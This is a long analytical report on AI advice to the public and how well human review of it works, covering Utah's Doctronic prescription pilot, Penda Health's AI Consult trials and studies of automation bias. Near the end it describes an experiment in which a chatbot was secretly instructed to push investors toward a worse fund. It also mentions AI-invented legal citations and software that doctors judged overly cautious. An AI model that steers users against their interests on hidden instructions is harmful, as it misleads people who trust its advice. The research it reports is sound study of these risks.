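The argument from freedom is about adults, so it gives little support to leaving Maya alone with her tutor. She is still learning what a good explanation looks like, and she didn't choose the chatbot. Someone who holds this view can accept special protections for children and still object if those protections require adults to prove their age.

People in crisis are a harder case. They may be adults with every right to decide for themselves, but this view depends on users being able to compare answers, doubt them and wait before acting, and someone who is thinking of suicide may be unable to do any of that. They may also have turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to talk to a human, so a rule that cuts off the conversation could leave them with nobody. Supporters of this view can accept an exception for people in crisis as long as the chatbot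 offers a way to reach help.

The third limit is that some errors in advice show only when it is too late. People learn to judge a source by finding out when it was wrong. A bad recipe is obvious at dinner, but a mistake in a home-made will may go unnoticed until the person who wrote it has died. Tom could get sensible answers from a chatbot for a year and have no reason to doubt its answer about his notice until the deadline had passed. Using a chatbot can also do harm that people don't notice at the time, such as the loss of legal confidentiality for what they typed.

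Even some critics of licensing don't want people to depend on a general chatbot for such questions. Engstrom and Engstrom call the legal information on the internet and in ChatGPT unreliable, and would rather have courts offer their own AI tools. They point out that the rules on unauthorized practice hinder this, because those rules also bar court staff from giving tailored advice. With a court's chatbot, Tom would still make the final judgement, but the answer would come from an institution that knows the deadline.

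## The view that human oversight is a weak safeguard

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on someone, whether a tutor, a supervisor or Tom himself, to notice bad advice. Some critics doubt that people notice it often enough to matter. One group of these critics fears that a human reviewer gives institutions an excuse to use bad systems, while the other thinks that reviewers often make good systems worse.

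### Oversight as an excuse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. A typical algorithm gives a judge a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the system produces a particular result. His criticism therefore applies to prior approval and decision support, but not to later review of transcripts or to a developer's testing.

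Some of these policies forbid decisions made solely by a machine, a rule an agency can satisfy by having an official click "approve". Others require that officials be free to override the algorithm. Green argues that people tend to use this freedom badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official understands the system, can overrule it and doesn't rely on it too much. But in studies that Green cites, explanations sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

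If oversight fails this often, requiring it can do harm, because it reassures people about systems they would otherwise question. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. Green thinks this condition gives judges contradictory instructions. If the score may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway, there is no reason to use it, but if it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and its errors can then affect the outcome. He responds similarly to people who want officials to overrule an algorithm often, arguing that if it needs that much correction, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

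It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Green's evidence predates them and largely concerns risk scores and face matches, which give an official little to check. Ruth can at least open the benefits page her chatbot cites. Green also mentions an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation of a child welfare tool found that staff overrode many of its errors. His evidence is therefore a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever says oversight works, though it doesn't show that oversight must fail.

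His proposal has two stages. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight is effective. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Under the same rule, Citizens Advice would have to show that supervisors catch Caddy's wrong answers, and the 80% approval rate wouldn't be evidence of that.

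### Blame without control

Green also objects that the official who approved a result appears to have made the mistake, even though the agency's leaders chose the algorithm and designed the job around it. Madeleine Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a paper she first presented in 2016 and published in a journal in 2019. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on the person with the least control, which protects those who had more. An Eedi tutor with three or four chats open at once could take the blame in this way if she let a wrong number through.

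A human reviewer can also lead people to trust a system too much. In-Mind finds strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. Patients may trust an AI diagnosis more because a doctor signed it, even if the doctor changed nothing and couldn't explain it.

In-Mind draws on the work of Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, and recommends that institutions first decide what the overseer is for. Spotting errors is a different job from explaining a decision or giving someone a way to contest it, and a person who is bad at the first may be good at the others. The institution should then design the software, training and working conditions for the chosen job. In-Mind also cites Laux's 2024 article on institutionalised distrust and the AI Act when it warns against treating overseers as the last line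 of defence against every remaining risk. For a school, this would mean not relying on a teacher to catch whatever the developer's tests and the school's own instructions missed.

### When the reviewer knows less than the machine

The second group bases its argument on systems that work well. According to In-Mind, people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and where the AI is more expert than the person, human involvement tends to reduce accuracy. For instance, the physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes worsened more diagnoses than they improved. If that is typical, a rule requiring a doctor's approval makes patients pay and wait for advice that is no better, or slightly worse.

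Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, makes this case most boldly. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, calls the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The company's evidence is much more modest. It compared its AI with clinicians in 500 online urgent care consultations and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and their first-choice diagnoses in 81%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. Agreement with doctors can't show that the AI is safer than they are, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. Both of Doctronic's founders also co-wrote the study.

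A better argument for autonomy compares the software with the care people actually get. The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, points out that doctors often clear renewal requests from a queue, paying little attention to recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking a doctor. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Better access to renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking medicines for other reasons, but a safeguard that delays renewals can also lead to deaths.

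### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, and Doctronic's prescription renewal service was running by January 2026. A patient proves their identity and confirms that they are in Utah. The software then checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the request to a doctor, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The pilot is a narrow test of autonomous advice, because a doctor has already chosen the treatment.

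The state further limited the risk with the list of about 190 drugs, which excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Doctronic must report each month how often its doctors agree with the software, and the state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

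Oversight moves in phases from prior approval to later review. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter rule, under which each group of medicines needs its own 250, because a good record with birth control pills is no evidence of how Doctronic will perform with blood thinners. The state must also approve the move to phase 2. According to the office, Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot, has numerical targets.

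| Phase | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy gets it | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| 2. Doctors check afterwards | 10% of cases | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| 3. Doctors check samples | Random sampling | Random sampling every month |

Even in phase 2, a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one of the company's doctors.

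### The first results

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages, which work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests:

| The software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6 |
| Don't renew, pass to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9 |

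In the first row, disagreeing meant asking for more information. In the second, it meant that the doctor thought the software too cautious.

The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The figure rises to 97% if it includes renewals that only a second doctor found appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could only raise the figure. A second review of the approved renewals might have lowered it. Neither figure would be high enough to leave phase 1 under Legion's standard, although the two companies may calculate agreement differently.

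The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the disagreements reflect differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the software. Supporters of autonomy can say that the software is about as good as another doctor, while Green could ask how much protection a review offers if its result depends on which doctor does it.

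There is even less evidence on patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by tricking the system. The pilot was still in phase 1 after about seven months, so these results describe software backed by a doctor and can't show how patients fare without one.

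Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more medications, because doctors had found many of its refusals overly cautious. That would help patients who were refused for no good reason. But some of the agreement figures would then come from a more cautious version than the one that eventually works alone, so the software should return to phase 1 after a major change of this kind.

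### What a reviewer might still add

Even if the software makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, defenders of review can still appeal to accountability. Utah puts a licensed physician's name on every renewal, including those that no physician has read. Under the agreement, that physician can't be professionally disciplined merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue. This comes close to Elish's crumple zone, since the physician's name is on a decision that the software made. But the state also requires companies to insure against malpractice claims or cover the cost themselves, and it told Doctronic to remove a clause saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Such rules can hold a company accountable without a doctor reading each request, so accountability alone is a weak reason for prior approval.

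A better reason to involve a clinician is context. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when renewing a prescription. A clinician can work out whether the drug is causing it. The state concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness. A record of which prescriptions a patient has collected won't show that their kidneys are failing or that they are pregnant.

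But a doctor who approves renewals from a queue doesn't see the rash either. Aaron's example is a better argument for regular appointments than for a doctor's signature on every renewal. The state proposed a similar approach for certain blood thinners, with questions about bleeding before each renewal and a visit to a physician after about 90 days. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients in general to share their full medical records or book a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

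One of the state's reasons for not making this compulsory was that a physician already reviewed every renewal in phase 1. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only afterwards, asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician still reviewed every refill. That was true, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the software can do without that review. Green's warning applies here because the physician's presence helped justify a system meant to run without one.

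Review may also catch rare failures. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient. The first 250 renewals in a medication group would then have a 78% chance of including no such case (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78), and the group could leave phase 1 with a perfect record. In phase 2, checking a random 10% of cases would miss nine in ten of the dangerous renewals, and would probably catch the rest only after the patients had collected their pills. A doctor who reads every request has a chance to stop all of them if she stays attentive.

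### Testing the reviewer

The two groups agree that institutions should test human review like any other safety measure, by measuring how much harm it prevents and how much delay and expense it adds. Agreement rates don't measure either. For Doctronic, independent experts could examine the roughly six in every 100 renewals that the first doctor questioned, along with a sample of those the doctor approved, without knowing which were which. If most of the questioned renewals were safe and mistakes were just as common among the approved ones, the doctor's review would be delaying renewals without making them much safer.

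Utah has started an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot, and in October 2026 it announced a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state authorised three more pilots at the same time. One of them, August AI, will also renew prescriptions, and review will move from before renewals to after them, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Another, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals to cover new prescriptions for acne.

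The groups still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency had proved its case and the public had approved it. Utah publishes its agreements, but its own medical board had no say before the first one took effect. Supporters of autonomy think waiting also harms patients, especially those with no doctor to renew their prescriptions. Their argument is strongest for drugs that are dangerous to stop and fairly safe to continue, and much weaker for drugs that can do serious damage before anyone notices.

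## Do professionals correct wrong AI advice?

A person who checks a fairly accurate chatbot can reject more right answers than wrong ones. A similar problem arises when a professional corrects the answers. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the professional fixes a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, review changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

The first term is the gain from mistakes the reviewer fixes, and the second is the loss from mistakes she introduces. Take an invented reviewer who fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, and give her 1,000 answers from each of two AIs:

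| | AI that is right 92% of the time | AI that is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 32 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | about 28 | about 29 |
| Wrong answers after review | about 76 | about 47 |
| Accuracy after review | 92.4% | 95.3% |

A reviewer who is equally careful with both AIs slightly improves the weaker one's advice and makes the better one's advice worse. Review stops helping once the AI's accuracy, *a*, exceeds *c*/(*c* + *s*), where *c* is the share of wrong advice she corrects and *s* is the share of right advice she changes to wrong. For this reviewer, that threshold is 93%.

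The severity of the errors can reverse either result. With the better AI, her review is still worthwhile if the 12 mistakes she fixes are on average more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the 29 she makes. With the weaker AI, patients would be better off without her review if she corrected misspelled drug names but introduced wrong doses.

### Catching planted errors

Researchers measuring *c* must know which answers are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them, and the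 other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for the group given flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

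Even that 62% isn't a rate of correction, because some physicians never saw the errors. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows only that bad advice does harm compared with good advice, even to trained physicians. It doesn't show how often physicians who read a wrong answer correct it.

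Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing prior approval by having physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the draft stated something false or left something out. The invented reviewer's 40% may therefore be too high.

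In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and objected to 44% of the planted errors, but also to 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection to an error had corrected the rating, and every objection to a correct rating had made it wrong, review would have improved the ratings overall only for an AI that was right less than about 81% of the time. The experts caught 55% of errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. If better models make subtler errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

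Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinics, cites a finding that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected notes produced by speech recognition. Those drafts were poor, though, and a clinician correcting one was in the room and knows what was said. A supervisor at Citizens Advice was not at the client's meeting, so she has less to compare the draft with.

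### Ignoring good advice

Professionals also reject correct advice or fail to get it from the chatbot. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 US physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases with their usual resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists explanations that the researchers offered but did not test in the trial, including poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

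The same group did better the following year with cases about treatment and next steps, which often have no single right answer. GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 percentage points, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of that trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, so they added nothing measurable to its performance.

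Trials like these can mislead if one picks them singly, and the best summary comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published an update covering 420 papers on generative AI. They report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

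| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helps people, but on average a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 results by which was stronger. Where the person was stronger, the pair beat the person by 0.46, and where the AI was stronger, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. The arithmetic of review predicts this pattern.

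The averages cover very different tasks, including creative ones that have little to do with checking advice. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The more serious problem is that the experiments measured how the AI performed alone for only 171 of the 1,955 results. The other 91% can show that professionals do better with AI, but not that they improve on what the AI would have done without them.

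### AI Consult in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians decide first and a tool called AI Consult then checks their work. These clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Whenever they finish a section of a patient's record, the tool sends the record to GPT-4o. A green tick means there are no concerns. Yellow marks advice that clinicians can choose to open. Red is a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

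*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who did. The absolute reduction is less impressive, since the study's figures imply treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it, and pairs of raters agreed only moderately better than chance about whether a record contained an error.

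*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial with outside researchers. The trial again used GPT-4o and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. An expert panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

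*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US public radio network NPR published by Michigan Public, describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% refers to the odds of treatment failure after adjustment for the clinic and clinician, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw count of treatment failures was slightly higher with AI. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because so few primary care patients have bad outcomes.

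In the trial, the experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since so few alerts were bad, most of these clinicians must have erred by doing too little with good advice rather than by trusting the AI too much.

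### Benefits, debt and law

The trial closest to Ruth's work at her charity involved 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles get public benefits. Nava, which built a chatbot for such caseworkers, describes the experiment on its website. The caseworkers answered hard multiple-choice questions about what a client was entitled to, some with chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers varied. They got 49% right without suggestions and about 76% right, a gain of 27 percentage points, with suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate.

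That is a large improvement, but anyone who had copied every suggestion would have scored at least 96%. The caseworkers lost at least 20 points by overruling a chatbot that was nearly always right, so their *s* was at least 0.2, far higher than the invented reviewer's 0.03. This was partly excusable, because nobody had shown them that this chatbot deserved more trust than one that was right half the time. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in a separate 14-week pilot tended to use the chatbot less over time.

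Evidence from debt advice is newer but weaker. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports that advisers at the UK's National Debtline tried out more than 500 AI-drafted letters summarising calls with clients. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only light editing, which took less than two to three minutes. Like the approval rates for LearnLM and Caddy, these figures don't count errors the advisers missed.

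Lawyers have failed at the much easier task of checking that a case exists. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving material invented by AI, such as nonexistent cases. Of these, 1,264 were from 2026. Some of the people involved had no lawyer, but courts have also punished many lawyers, and a few of the matters involve judges' own orders. Looking up a case takes a minute and needs no special skill, so the lawyers lacked either the time or the inclination to do it. The tracker can't show how often lawyers miss invented cases, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer found one and removed it.

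### What makes review work

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did no better than those who saw it first, although answering first seems sensible because it gives physicians an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The trial tested 70 US physicians on the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used in 2024. GPT-4 was instructed to set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and to criticise both sets of diagnoses. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, and answers without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

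Physicians who decided first pasted their own answers into the chat. GPT-4's list was supposed to be independent, but it then contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. Anyone who wants an independent second opinion should get the AI's answer before showing it the professional's. Even so, physicians' answers improved in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and got worse in 12.

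Penda learned that a clinician can also decide too early. In testing, Penda first had the AI check a record when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

Interrupting professionals only when there is a problem saves their attention for the cases that need it, but clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often. In early tests, AI Consult showed red alerts too often for gaps in a patient's history. Penda relaxed the rule because acting on all of these alerts would have required too big a change in how its clinicians record histories.

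An alert can help even without an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players play some games in which an AI gave them the best move at critical moments, and others in which it only flagged that the moment was critical. Being given the move helped more at that moment, but players made more mistakes on the moves that followed. Flags improved both the critical moves and the later ones. For strong players, a flag helped over 70% as much as the move itself. It helped weaker players less, presumably because knowing that a position is critical is less useful if you can't find the best move. Similarly, a flag on a chatbot's answer about benefits might be enough for a supervisor but not for a trainee.

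Flags can also help people catch the AI's own mistakes. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case. The light was based on the average rating from three AI models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result with a newer model, but half the cases contained a serious planted error. If only one answer in fifty were wrong, most red lights could be false alarms, and physicians might stop looking at them.

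Whether professionals have time for these checks depends on their workload. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' second trial spent about two minutes longer on each case when they had GPT-4. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, so two minutes would be a sixth or more of each visit. AI Consult barely lengthened visits, perhaps because clinicians didn't have to ask it anything. Good AI can also make people less careful even when they have time to check. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

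The last factor is feedback. During the first month of Penda's 2025 study, clinicians who could see AI Consult's red alerts left the flagged problems unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed each of them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Penda had also made the software faster by then, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. In the later randomised trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, clinicians still ignored a lot of good advice.

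Penda's feedback rewarded clinicians for following the AI's alerts, a good habit only while nearly all the alerts are right. To train people to catch the AI's errors, an institution would have to mix known mistakes into their work and tell them which ones they missed.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the ability to spot mistakes in it. That would lower *c* just as people came to rely on it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this worry and cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who warned of such a risk in an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. An observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes in the hospitals at the same time, and AI that helps a doctor find growths in the bowel differs from a chatbot that drafts advice.

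The evidence from Penda suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the AI's first check came up red fell over the study from 45% to 35% for clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% for those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Because GPT-4o assigned the ratings, clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it wouldn't flag. The study lasted eleven weeks, and nobody tested how clinicians performed without the tool afterwards.

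The chess players' mistakes after the AI stopped advising them seem to be lapses of concentration within a game, not a loss of skill. Together, these studies show that using AI can make people better or worse at working without it. Professionals get less practice making decisions when a tool drafts every answer than when it checks decisions they have already made. That is a good reason to expect more loss of skill under prior approval than at Penda, but no trial has compared the two over several years.

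### A trial with an unreviewed arm

To find out whether review improves advice, researchers need to compare AI answers that a professional has reviewed with AI answers that nobody has. Caddy would be a good place to do this, and the first stage need not put any client at risk. Supervisors would review drafts as usual, and benefits specialists would then grade both the draft and the approved answer without knowing which was which. This would directly measure *c* and *s*, and how serious the errors were in the drafts and in the approved answers. Vedadi and colleagues did something similar with g-AMIE's notes, but in 60 invented cases.

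That stage couldn't measure how much harm delay does, or whether advisers are more careful when they know that no supervisor has checked the answer. To measure both, the charity would have to assign questions at random to three groups: an AI draft that goes straight to the adviser, an AI draft that a supervisor approves first, and an answer that a supervisor writes without AI. It could begin with low-risk questions, and stop if the unreviewed drafts did harm. The trial should run for months, because supervisors may become less alert over time, and include days without AI to test whether they are losing their skills.

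Such a study would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 2,000 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that review lowered accuracy from 97% to 95.3%, as in the invented example, and about 58,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting that it raised accuracy from 92% to 92.4%. Caddy's first trial covered a little over 1,000 calls.

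## Can people tell good chatbot advice from bad?

Tom has no supervisor to read the chatbot's answer first, so he has to check it himself. He could miss his deadline even if he asks a sensible question. The chatbot might give him the wrong date, and he might believe it. It might correctly give different dates for two kinds of tenancy, and he might use the wrong one. Or it might give him the right date, and he might ignore it because a friend told him something else. Telling people to be sceptical of chatbots may protect them from wrong dates, but it won't help them understand a complicated answer, and it could lead more of them to ignore a correct one.

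### Good advice that gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 UK adults on ten invented medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. People had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

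Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it answers. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. The experiment ran from August to October 2024.

The models did well on their own, but much of what they knew never reached the user. This is how often a relevant condition came up:

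| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names one when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

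The second drop is more surprising because the relevant condition was already on the screen. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. Part of the drop may reflect their shorter lists, since someone who names only one condition has fewer chances to include a relevant one.

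People with a chatbot chose the right course of action in at most 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming relevant conditions. The models' own advice was also a problem in this study, because even when given the whole scenario, they picked the right course only 56.3% of the time on average. Many people would therefore have ended up with the wrong answer even if they and the chatbot had communicated perfectly.

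Developers may miss these problems if they test a chatbot with another model playing the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

The study is limited because nobody in it was actually ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully, but they might also panic.

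### When the chatbot promotes the wrong choice

In Bean and colleagues' study, people often failed to use good advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people followed a chatbot's advice much more readily, whether or not it was good for them.

Investors in this online experiment first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end. Whatever the market did, the first fund was better for amounts up to 66 units per period and the second from 67 upwards. Before any gains or losses, someone who invested 50 units per period would keep (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 units with the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 with the second. Someone who invested 100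 would keep 89.18 with the first and 91.18 with the second.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others had to consult GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had randomly instructed to promote either the better fund or the worse one. The investors didn't know about this instruction. A third group got advice from another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund:

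| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person earning a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

People were somewhat less likely to follow bad advice than good advice. About 66% followed the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 87% when it promoted the better one. But without advice, only about 36% would have chosen the worse fund.

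Telling investors about a conflict of interest didn't protect them. Those who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank would earn a bonus if they chose a certain fund, but not which one, and they followed the chatbot just as often. In a smaller, exploratory part of the experiment, professional financial advisers were more persuasive than the lay advisers but less persuasive than the chatbot.

Users who can't judge advice can still benefit from it if it is usually good. If a chatbot promotes the better fund with probability *q*, the share of investors who choose that fund should be about

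87.2*q* + 34.4(1 − *q*)

As long as *q* is above about 0.55, this is higher than the 63.7% who chose it without advice. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, in 1,000 tests with randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99% of the time. An honest version would therefore probably have helped investors a great deal, even though many couldn't have spotted a dishonest one. This supports letting people use chatbots without a professional's approval, but it weakens the claim that users' own judgement keeps them safe, because their safety in this experiment depended mostly on whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions.

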